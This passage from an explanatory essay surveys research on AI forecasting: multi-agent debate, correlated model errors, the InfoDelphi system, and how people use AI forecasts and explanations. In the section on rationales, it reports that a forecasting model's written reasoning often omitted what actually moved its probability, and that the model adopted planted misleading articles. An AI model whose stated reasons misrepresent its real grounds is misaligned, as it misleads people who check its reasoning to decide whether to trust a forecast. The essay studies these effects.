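| 1 | 8% | 40% |
| 2 | 23% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% |
| 4 | 26% | 70% |
| 5 | 8% | 80% |

The beliefs in the last column average 60% when weighted by their chances. In every later round, the weighted average of the possible new beliefs also equals the belief held just before that round, whatever happened earlier. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

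A forecaster who learns something should, on average, believe more strongly in the right answer. In the earlier example of two forecasters with independent evidence, each one's belief in the right answer rose from 50% to an average of 62.5%. In the urn model the average doesn't rise, so the copies learn nothing from the exchange.

Exchanging answers can even make the copies slightly less accurate. If the five copies vote on their first answers, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they exchange answers once before voting, it is right 66.7% of the time, because all five urns have moved together and their errors are less likely to cancel out. If the copies reported their beliefs as forecasts on a yes/no question, the expected Brier score would worsen from 0.160 to 0.172, because the exchange adds random movement to the forecasts without moving them towards the truth.

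Choi and colleagues tested the idea with groups of five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B, on seven sets of questions that included maths, medicine and common sense. A single copy of Qwen was right 72% of the time on average, the best form of debate reached 74%, and a vote on the first answers reached 77%. For Llama the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. Most of the benefit of using several copies therefore came from voting, which doesn't require the copies to read each other's answers.

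The copies' individual accuracy stayed roughly level across debate rounds on most question sets, as the theory predicts. But on arithmetic, accuracy fell from 81% for a single copy of Qwen to an average of 54% across the copies after the first round of debate, and on school maths problems it fell from 87% to 77%. Debate therefore did harm in some cases, which the urn model doesn't predict.

The theorem also depends heavily on ignoring the content of the reasons. If sound arguments persuade readers more often than faulty ones, right answers add more balls than wrong ones and the result no longer holds. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues, in which a response that fits the truth well makes the next round more accurate. The two theorems don't contradict each other because they make different assumptions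 about whether readers can recognize a good answer.

Even when a group uses different models, represented by urns with different starting mixtures, its average belief is still a martingale if the urns start with the same number of balls and everyone sees everyone's answers. If mixed groups do learn from each other, as some of the experiments suggest, something outside the urn model must be responsible.

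### What gives right answers an advantage

The simplest way to break the martingale is to stop copies from changing correct answers. When Choi and colleagues did this with copies of Qwen, accuracy on formal logic questions after five rounds rose from about 50% to 68%. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answers. They also tried a usable substitute, in which copies kept any answer that matched the majority. This improved on ordinary debate, but its average accuracy was still slightly below that of a simple vote.

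Confidence can also give right answers an advantage. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if copies give more weight to confident answers, and confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises. Suppose each of the five copies in the urn example adds a fraction of a ball equal to its confidence, which averages 0.8 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones. A typical round, with three right answers and two wrong, adds 2.4 balls for the right answer and 1.0 for the wrong one, so belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 64%. If the two averages were reversed, it would fall to 56%. Silver, Mellers and Tetlock found that groups of people similarly benefited from discussion when the more accurate members were also the more confident.

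AI models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to state better-calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others. On a test covering 57 subjects, Qwen was right 76.9% of the time using debate with confidence, 76.4% using a vote and 72.7% using ordinary debate. Llama scored 72.0%, 71.1% and 68.0%, in the same order. The training therefore recovered all the accuracy that ordinary debate lost relative to voting, but it beat voting by less than one percentage point. Such training also needs many questions with known answers, which forecasters have to wait for.

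Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested debates between pairs of different models. When only one of GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 started with the right answer, fewer than half of the debates ended with both models giving it. Sharing calibrated confidence raised accuracy on general knowledge questions from 78% to 83% when GPT-4o-mini debated a larger Llama model. Part of that gain could come from how Lin and Hooi settled disagreements, since they picked the more confident model's answer when they had confidence scores and chose at random when they didn't. But the accuracy of Llama's own final answers also rose, from 77% to 83%, which the tie-breaking rule can't explain.

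Training can also change how copies judge what they read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that the expected belief in the right answer rises if training makes each copy's private criticism of the debate favour that answer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Debate Helps* that a group succeeds only if someone proposes the right answer and the group then recognizes it. Suppose a vote gets 70 out of 100 questions right, and on another 15 at least one copy had the right answer but was outvoted. If debate corrects 6 of those 15 but changes 4 of the original 70 to wrong answers, the group gets two more questions right overall. Debate can also help by producing a right answer that no copy had at first.

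In their tests, copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B did no better with debate than with voting, while copies of the newer Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% accuracy with debate and 71.6% with voting. This suggests that better models may be better at recognizing a good answer. But nearly four fifths of the gap comes from 60 morality questions, where debate raised accuracy from 30% to 50%. On the other seven question sets, the average gain was less than one percentage point.

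The first requirement is easy to meet for a yes/no forecast, because most groups will include someone who leans each way. It is harder to tell which side has the better case before the event happens.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Mixed groups help only if their members make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, most with ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

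Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A group of leading models from different companies may therefore be less varied than it appears. However, random choice is a weak baseline for judging similarity, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who took the same exam would also share mistakes more often than random choice would predict.

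*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

Yes/no questions produce high correlations by themselves, so that conclusion is too strong. If an event happens, almost every forecaster's number is too low, and if it doesn't, almost every number is too high. The two forecasters in the earlier example, who each say 75% or 25% based on independent evidence, have errors with a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.77 therefore can't show that the three models had the same information or reasoned in the same way. A fair comparison would measure people's errors on the same questions.

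The correlation does limit what averaging can achieve, whatever its cause. If several forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging n of them multiplies the expected squared error by

r + (1 − r)/n

With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models' forecasts removes about 15% of the error, and averaging more can remove at most 23%. Combining the evidence can remove more, as it did in the two-forecaster example, so the models could still benefit from reading each other's reasons.

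*TimeSeek* (2026), which compares models with prediction markets, is less discouraging. The size of a model's errors correlated only weakly or moderately with the size of the market's (0.19 to 0.41), which suggests that models and markets fail on partly different questions. These correlations measure whether the larger errors fall on the same questions, so they aren't comparable with the figure of 0.77.

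### When a debate ends in the wrong agreement

Similar models may agree on a wrong answer from the start or persuade each other of one during debate. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each happened when Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered 4,158 difficult multiple-choice questions and then debated for three more rounds.

The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (24%) they ended up unanimous and wrong. The share was highest in law (35%) and lowest in maths (12%), where a reader can check an argument step by step. Forecasting is probably more like law in this respect.

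On another 117 questions, about 5% of those on which the models agreed at first, they agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimity before a debate was therefore a much better sign of accuracy than unanimity after one. The disputed questions were also harder, so this doesn't prove that debating caused the errors. Debate followed by a vote was more accurate overall than a vote on the first answers, so this mixed group did better than the urn model predicts.

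The models tended to be less confident when they agreed on a wrong answer than when they agreed on the right one. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the three models gave to each option. The average for the agreed answer was below 95% in 79% of cases where that answer was wrong, but in only 27% of cases where it was right. Checking the models' confidence as well as their agreement can therefore help identify shared errors.

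### Giving each copy different documents

If copies make the same mistakes partly because they read the same material, one remedy is to give them different material. In July 2026, Yuante Li and colleagues tested this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* with a system called InfoDelphi. It uses three copies of GPT-5.4-mini and works as follows:

1. A search collects up to 20 documents about a question, and a program ranks them by how well their words match it.
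2. The top half go into a pool that every copy reads. The program deals out the rest like playing cards, so each copy also gets a few private documents.
3. Each copy forecasts alone and writes a rationale that cites the documents it relies on.
4. Each copy reads the others' rationales and the full text of any document they cited, but not their probabilities. It then gives a revised forecast.
5. The system averages the three revised forecasts.

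The system finally adjusts the average with a fixed formula, but the scores here are from before that step unless stated otherwise.

The researchers withhold the probabilities because they expect readers to anchor on a number. Readers also can't tell from a number which document caused a disagreement, whereas they can learn from a rationale that cites its sources what is in a document nobody else has read.

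To show why splitting the documents should help, they divide each copy's error into a part that comes from the shared documents and a part that comes from its private ones. If s is the weight on the shared part, and the private errors are independent of each other and of the shared one, the correlation between two copies' errors is

s²A / (s²A + (1 − s)²B)

where A is the variance of the shared error and B is the variance of each private error. With s at one half and equal variances, this is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If everything is shared, s is 1 and so is the correlation, and averaging the copies removes no error.

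The formula supports splitting less than it seems to, because a copy that reads fewer documents also has less information. The researchers consider a case where each document has an independent random error and each copy averages the documents it reads. If the error variance for one document is 1, the average of three InfoDelphi copies, each with 10 shared documents and about 3 private ones, has an error variance of 0.0625. That is 17% lower than the 0.075 for copies that all read the same 13 or so documents. But if every copy read all 20 documents, the variance would be even lower, at 0.05.

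By this reasoning, the first forecasts should be worse when copies split the evidence than when each copy reads all of it. Splitting can produce better first forecasts only if copies handle a full set of documents badly, for instance by all giving too much weight to the same vivid but misleading one. Finding out whether they do requires experiments.

### Would Sabrina Carpenter say "nervous"?

The researchers illustrate the problem with a question from Polymarket: would the singer Sabrina Carpenter say the word "nervous" during her appearance on the television show *Saturday Night Live* on 18 October 2025? She did not. These are the three copies' probabilities that she would:

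| Copy | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 28% |
| 2 | 72% | 24% |
| 3 | 22% | 23% |
| Average | 54% | 25% |

Copies 1 and 2 relied on a recent interview in which Carpenter had used the word. Copy 3 argued that any particular word is unlikely to come up in one short appearance, and that the documents confirmed only that she would be on the show. The other two read this argument, adopted it, and lowered their forecasts by 40 and 48 points. Copy 3 barely changed its forecast, so the copies didn't just move toward their average. Their final average forecast of 25% had a Brier score of 0.06. When three copies read all the documents and also saw each other's probabilities, they settled on 68% and scored 0.46.

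The researchers' record of the case casts doubt on their claim that splitting the documents kept one copy from being swayed by the interview. Copies 1 and 2 both cited the interview in their first forecasts, and each private document goes to only one copy, so the interview must have been among the shared documents. Copy 3 therefore had it too, but was not persuaded. Its other documents may explain why, but so may chance, since copies of a model can answer differently even when they read the same thing.

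The argument that changed the other copies' forecasts also contained no private fact. It was a point about base rates (how often similar events happen), which any copy could have made. The case is therefore a good example of a rationale correcting an error, but not of private evidence spreading through a group.

Another case fits the theory better. The question was whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by 30 November, and the market had opened after their summit in Alaska on 15 August. Two copies counted the summit and gave 97%. The third had private documents describing the summit as a past event, with no further meeting planned, and gave 3%. After the exchange, all three gave 8% or lower, and no meeting took place.

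Splitting the documents doesn't help when they all contain the same misleading detail. The three copies gave probabilities of 94%, 94% and 96% that Starbucks would say "comparable sales" on an earnings call, and their forecasts barely changed after they read each other's rationales. The company's documents used the phrase "comparable store sales", which didn't count, and none of the copies noticed the difference.

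### Which part of InfoDelphi helps?

The researchers tested the design on 250 Polymarket questions that closed between September and December 2025, removing or changing one part at a time. Every version used the same documents.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.1647 |
| Everyone reads everything and sees reasons without probabilities | 0.1649 |
| Documents dealt at random instead of by relevance | 0.1665 |
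| Copies see only each other's probabilities | 0.1687 |
| No exchange | 0.1698 |
| Everyone reads everything and sees reasons and probabilities | 0.1815 |

Exchanging rationales improved the score by 0.0051 compared with no exchange and by 0.0040 compared with exchanging only numbers, but neither difference was statistically significant. With 250 questions, a modest benefit could easily go undetected, so the experiment doesn't establish whether reading reasons helps. Schneider and Schramm also gave different information to copies of one model and found no gain from the exchange.

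The only significant loss came when every copy read all the documents and saw the others' probabilities as well as their reasons. The researchers attribute this mainly to the lack of private documents, but the full system also hid the copies' probabilities from each other. When the researchers hid the probabilities and still let every copy read everything, the score was 0.1649, practically the same as the full system's. On these questions, then, withholding the probabilities helped as much as splitting the documents.

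The copies seem to herd. When they had the same documents and saw each other's numbers, one exchange removed about three quarters of the spread between their forecasts, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. They converged much less when they had different documents and didn't see each other's numbers. But no version of the experiment combined split documents with both reasons and numbers, so we can't tell whether private evidence keeps copies from moving toward each other's numbers.

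Results on a second dataset, 231 questions from a benchmark called FutureX, suggest the opposite. The full system, which splits the documents, scored 0.2212 (lower is better). When everyone read everything, the score was 0.2433 with numbers and 0.2426 without them, so hiding the numbers made almost no difference. Splitting the documents improved the score by 0.0214 over the version without numbers, a significant difference. Private evidence therefore seems to help on some questions, though the experiments don't show which ones.

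How much evidence is private seems to matter little. On the Polymarket questions, the system scored about the same whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents were shared. According to the formula, with equal variances, the correlation between the copies' errors should have risen from 0.16 to 0.84 over that range. The researchers attribute this to copies citing their private documents, which spreads the evidence to the whole group and makes the original split less important. That is plausible, but it also means the formula is of little use for predicting how accurate the final forecasts will be.

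The systems that InfoDelphi beat also set a low standard. Only 23.2% of the Polymarket events happened, and someone who answered 23.2% to every question would have scored 0.1782, better than all nine rival methods, including debate at 0.1815. On FutureX, the constant forecast scored 0.2290 and also beat all nine. The constant forecast has an unfair advantage, because nobody knows in advance the exact share of events that will happen, but a useful forecasting system should still beat it. InfoDelphi did, by 0.0135 on Polymarket and 0.0078 on FutureX.

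The rival methods' forecasts did contain some information about which events would happen. Given one Polymarket event that happened and one that didn't, debate gave the higher probability to the one that happened 71% of the time, compared with 76% for InfoDelphi and 50% for guessing. Debate lost to the constant forecast because it was too confident that events would happen. Once the researchers adjusted both systems' probabilities with their formula, InfoDelphi's lead over debate was no longer significant on either dataset.

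When the documents are split, each copy reads only about two thirds of the material, so InfoDelphi processed about 20% less text than debate did with the same number of calls to the model.

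## When people read an AI model's forecast and reasons

Many forecasters now ask a chatbot for its forecast, read its reasons and then decide for themselves. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes ordinary people's forecasts more accurate.

### A good assistant and a deliberately flawed one

In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. Each person had to consult an AI assistant at least once, and the researchers randomly assigned which one:

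- The good assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, one of the best models of the time, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. It was to start from base rates, weigh the evidence for and against its estimate, and give a range.
- The flawed assistant was the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident.
- The control group's assistant was a much weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts at all.

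The researchers scored people by how far their forecasts were from the true figures. To put the six questions on one scale, they trimmed the most extreme errors and divided the rest by the standard deviation of the control group's errors. These are the average errors:

| Question | Control | Good assistant | Flawed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
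| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the flawed one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. More skilled and less skilled forecasters benefited about equally, although the researchers measured skill with only three short questions.

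The question that affected these results most was about bitcoin's hash rate, which is the number of calculations its network performs per second. In the unit the question used, the answer was in the hundreds of millions, but many people gave numbers that looked like bitcoin's price, which was around $40,000. People with the flawed assistant made this mistake less often, for reasons the researchers don't know, and their median forecast was about 100,000 times higher than the other groups' medians.

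Without the bitcoin question, errors were 41% lower with the good assistant and 29% lower with the flawed one, and the difference between the two became significant. The researchers had not planned to leave the question out, but doing so is reasonable because confusing a hash rate with a price reveals little about how people use advice.

The experiment had no group working without an assistant, though the researchers think the assistants probably did no harm. It also can't separate the effect of reasons from that of numbers, because the two GPT-4-Turbo assistants offered both and the control assistant was told to offer no forecasts. It didn't measure calibration, since people forecast quantities and not probabilities.

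### Why the flawed assistant helped

When the researchers put the six questions directly to the flawed assistant, its answers were between 13% and 471% too high. The good assistant's answers were within 20% of the truth on four of the six.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people benefited from talking a question through with a capable model that would discuss numbers. That may be part of it, but a simpler explanation is that even the flawed assistant gave answers of roughly the right size. Its forecast for the number of commercial flights was 46% too high, yet the people who used it had an average error of only 0.03 on that question. This could happen if the control group's guesses were so scattered that a 46% error was small by comparison, in which case even a poor estimate could teach a lot to someone who had no idea how many flights there are.

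The results for the crowd fit this explanation. Without the bitcoin question, the flawed assistant lowered the average individual error from 0.67 to 0.47, but the researchers' median-based measure of the crowd's error rose from 0.15 to 0.28. The crowd's error with the good assistant was 0.11. Apparently the flawed assistant prevented wild guesses, which barely affect a median, but also pulled typical answers away from the truth. With the bitcoin question included, the crowd using the flawed assistant did best, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about crowds.

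*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Andreas Fügener and colleagues also found that AI advice can make individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate. People who consult the same model share its mistakes. Chakravorti and colleagues avoided direct advice by having people and AI agents trade in the same prediction market on whether published studies would replicate. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat markets of AI agents alone, though not in marketing or education, and each field had only five studies.

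A flawed adviser would probably help less with forecasts of yes/no events. Everyone already knows that a probability lies between 0 and 100%, so forecasters gain less from learning the rough size of the answer.

### People who do worse than their adviser

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4-Turbo, and people may now do better by accepting a model's forecast as it is. It is therefore no longer enough to ask whether a model helps people forecast.

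Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, describes a small pilot study of this. Teams of three discussed live Polymarket questions that closed between November 2025 and January 2026, and each member gave an individual forecast. Some teams had no AI, and others had one of four models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming later sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

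| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI had an average score of about 0.136, only slightly better than people without AI and much worse than the models alone. Even the people who adopted the model's answer did much worse than the models, so either they didn't copy it accurately or the models answered differently in conversation.

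The nine people who reasoned with the model forecast well, but this is weak evidence that reasoning with a model causes good forecasts. They scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning, and Ming warns that the comparison between groups is only descriptive. Because the questions were live, some of these people may have seen the market price, which scored about as well as they did. The nine people who instead checked a prior guess with the model did worse than someone answering 50% to every question. Ming says they used it to confirm what they already thought.

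In a side experiment, 30 other people used a model that asked them questions but withheld its forecasts. Those who would otherwise have adopted its forecast scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI. So seeing the forecast seems to be what helps, at least for people who tend to adopt it.

When the adviser is this much better, even averaging can be a mistake. If a person scores 0.147 and a model scores 0.055, averaging their forecasts beats using the model's alone only if the forecasts typically differ by more than 43 percentage points. Most people in that position should give the model's forecast nearly all the weight.

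Other studies also find it hard for people and AI models together to improve on the better of the two. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared people's and models' forecasts of how new ventures would fare. Combining the best person's forecasts with the best model's was no better than using the best model alone, although the people never read the models' forecasts. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, but usually beat both when the person was better.

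According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, so they forecast better than most people who consult them. Reading a system's reasons is worthwhile only if it helps these people recognize when the system is wrong.

### What reasons add to a bare prediction

Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases. People accept its correct answers at a rate c, and replace its wrong answers with the right one at a rate r. Their accuracy is then

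a × c + (1 − a) × r

An AI model's reasons can improve people's accuracy by leading them to accept more of its correct answers or by helping them catch more of its wrong ones. If the reasons only increase trust, people accept more of its answers, both correct and wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with a task that resembles forecasting. They asked 320 people to predict, from a few facts, either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right 67% to 76% of the time. Some also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

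People followed the model significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. But no kind of explanation significantly improved their accuracy or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Explanations increased reliance on the model's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones.

An equal increase should have helped a little. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow both its right and its wrong predictions 10 points more often, they gain 7 points of accuracy from the right ones and lose 3 from the wrong ones. But they could get the same benefit by deciding to trust the model more, without reading anything. Explanations that increase people's trust in every prediction don't help them tell which predictions to trust.

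Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a very different result with logic questions from the US law-school admission test. They gave 80 university students ten difficult questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers had chosen the questions so that six of these answers were right and four were wrong. The students fell into four groups of 20:

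| What students saw | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points. By the formula above, 16 of those points came from accepting more correct answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Students who read the explanations were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

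Explanations had no such effect on visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer on their own, then after seeing an AI answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a larger experiment with 100 people, AI answers again helped a lot, while explanations made no significant difference.

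### Do reasons help when readers can check them?

One plausible explanation for these results is that reasons help people who can check them. A law-school logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. When the question is whether a student will pass, a reader can check that the explanation describes the student's age, absences and study time correctly, but can't check that they lead to the predicted result, because those facts don't determine whether the student will pass.

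The visual puzzles fit the theory less well, because their answers can be checked too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers found it hard to turn a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions. The experts' explanations are also a problem for the theory, because students who read them were right only 55.5% of the time on the same logic questions. Students rated the model's explanations as clearer, which may be part of the reason. Cohen and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause, because the experiments also used different models.

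The theory works better if "can check" means that a particular reader can check the reasons with reasonable effort. Even then, the reader may not do so. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people who reported medical training to answer medical licensing questions, read an AI analysis and answer again. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but the models were right 65% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting every AI answer.

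These readers showed some discernment. Those who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 36% of the time when the model was right and 17% of the time when it was wrong. Those who started with the right answer abandoned it 6% of the time when the model was right and 10% when it was wrong. But when participants explained why they had changed their answers, Cheng and colleagues found signs of deference to the AI as an authority in 59% of the cases they classified. No group saw only the models' answers, so the experiment can't show how much the analysis itself contributed.

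Looking things up doesn't always help. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people read GPT-4's answers and could research them online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong.

A reader can check only part of a model's forecast. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates and cites last month's inflation figure, a speech by the bank's governor and the share of similar meetings that ended in a cut. A reader can look these up and check that the model has understood the question. But nobody can check that the evidence justifies 70% rather than 55%. Even the outcome won't show which number was right, because a cut is quite likely at either probability.

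A model's rationale should therefore help most when it supplies a fact the reader didn't have or exposes a misreading. People benefited in these ways in RAND's experiments and in the discussions of replication studies. A rationale should help less when the reader has to judge how much each fact should count. Forecasting is then more like predicting whether a student will pass, a task in which explanations increased trust without improving accuracy. These are inferences from other tasks, because neither Schoenegger and colleagues nor Ming compared forecasters who saw only a model's number with those who also saw its reasons.

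### Arguments for both answers

If an explanation makes people trust wrong answers too much, showing them the case for the other answer might help. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Non-specialists were right only 55% of the time on their own.

Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave revised probabilities. Before the conversation, half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

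The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's answer in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. People who had read both arguments moved by 1.07 on average and the others by 1.60. From a starting point of 50%, these moves would lead to about 74% and 83%. The model was right three times in four, so someone with no other information should have gone from 50% to 75%, a move of 1.10. Reading both arguments therefore brought people, on average, close to the level of trust that the model's accuracy justified.

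Reading both arguments didn't make people significantly more accurate. Those who read both were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, while the model alone was right 75%. The arguments did help on the questions where the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

Some people also caught the model's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but the person ended up right. In 40 of them, the person drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation.

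People who had not read both arguments had better Brier scores, at 0.329 compared with 0.376, and the difference was significant. On the modern scale, both groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time, so the scores may be on Brier's original scale, which is twice as large. The group that read both arguments had the worse score despite being right slightly more often. Reading a case for the wrong answer may have made people less sure of their correct answers, which could explain the difference.

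Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found a similar effect with common-sense questions. People rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 to 5, after reading arguments that GPT-4o had written for it, against it or both. The researchers compared these ratings with earlier ones from people who had read no arguments.

| Question set | Answer | No arguments | Both arguments |
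|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | Right | 4.11 | 3.36 |
| Social situations | Wrong | 2.34 | 2.39 |
| General common sense | Right | 4.35 | 3.70 |
| General common sense | Wrong | 2.41 | 2.24 |

Reading both arguments lowered the ratings of right answers by about 0.7 points and barely changed those of wrong ones. The gap between them shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0 for social situations and from 1.9 to 1.5 for general common sense. A similar effect on a forecaster would make them worse at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

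When readers saw only an argument in favour of an answer, ratings rose for wrong answers but fell for right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may take this to mean it is merely plausible.

A model will write a case for either answer on request, so only the content of an argument can be evidence about which answer is right. Reading arguments for both answers helps people who would otherwise trust the model too much, but it may do harm when a reader's first judgment was sound and the arguments contain no new facts.

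### Does a rationale show where the number came from?

Even a sensible rationale may not describe how the model arrived at its probability. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* by removing evidence. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model its developer had trained for forecasting. Each question asked the model for a short answer, such as the name of the court where a hearing would take place, and the probability that the answer was right. Most questions came with several news articles.

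The test worked as follows:

1. The model answered each of 354 questions three times with all the articles, and the researchers averaged its probabilities.
2. They removed one article and had the model answer three more times. They repeated this for each article, which gave 1,303 comparisons.
3. They measured how much the average probability had changed.
4. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning had changed, beyond the variation that occurs when the model answers the same question twice.

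If the written reasoning reflected the grounds for the forecast, removing an article that mattered should have changed both the forecast and the reasoning. The probability changed by more than five percentage points in 460 comparisons, but in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all the comparisons, the correlation between changes in probability and changes in reasoning was only about 0.22.

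The 23% figure is rough. Each average came from only three answers, so some of the shifts in probability may have been random, and there would be no reason for the rationale to reflect those. The researchers also compared texts by their words and characters, which could miss a small edit that reverses an argument.

They then looked for signs of the change inside the model using a probe, a small program that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about the change that someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

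The model's rationales were much more likely to mention evidence that the researchers added. When they inserted a misleading article written by another AI model, the forecasting model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions. It mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence on another 15%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. The model showed poor judgment in accepting the false evidence, but its rationale usually pointed to the misleading article, which helps a reader who checks its sources.

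A further test suggests that the model's answer was often set before it wrote any reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues had a larger, 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately. On 67% of questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence was also nearly the same. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and rarely corrected an immediate answer that was wrong.

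The rationale can still be useful. The model had read the articles before it answered, so it could have used the evidence without writing anything down. A reader can also learn from an argument that didn't influence the forecast it came with. The base-rate argument in the Sabrina Carpenter case, for instance, was a good reason to lower the forecast, whatever led that copy of the model to its own number.

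An incomplete rationale matters more when a reader uses it to judge whether a forecast is independent of others. The AI system's rationale in the *Financial Times* test at least mentioned its reliance on markets, as Good Judgment pointed out. If it hadn't, the omission would have been weak evidence that the forecast was independent of them, because models can leave out evidence that influenced their forecasts.

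Sarfati and colleagues studied fairly small models, and larger ones may be better or worse at describing what their forecasts are based on. A reader who supplies the documents can repeat the test with any model by removing a source and asking for the forecast several more times. If the probability changes a lot, the source mattered, whether or not it appeared in the rationale.

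## Corrections that need no rival

A rival's rationale can help forecasters by giving them reasons to doubt their own forecasts. But forecasters can also look for such reasons themselves, and a formula can correct overconfidence without any reasons. If these methods work just as well, there is little reason to have forecasters exchange rationales.

### Listing reasons to doubt an answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked 73 volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. They answered ten questions normally. For another ten, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer, which took about three minutes per question. These are the results for the 68 people who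 gave usable answers:

| Measure | Normal | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |
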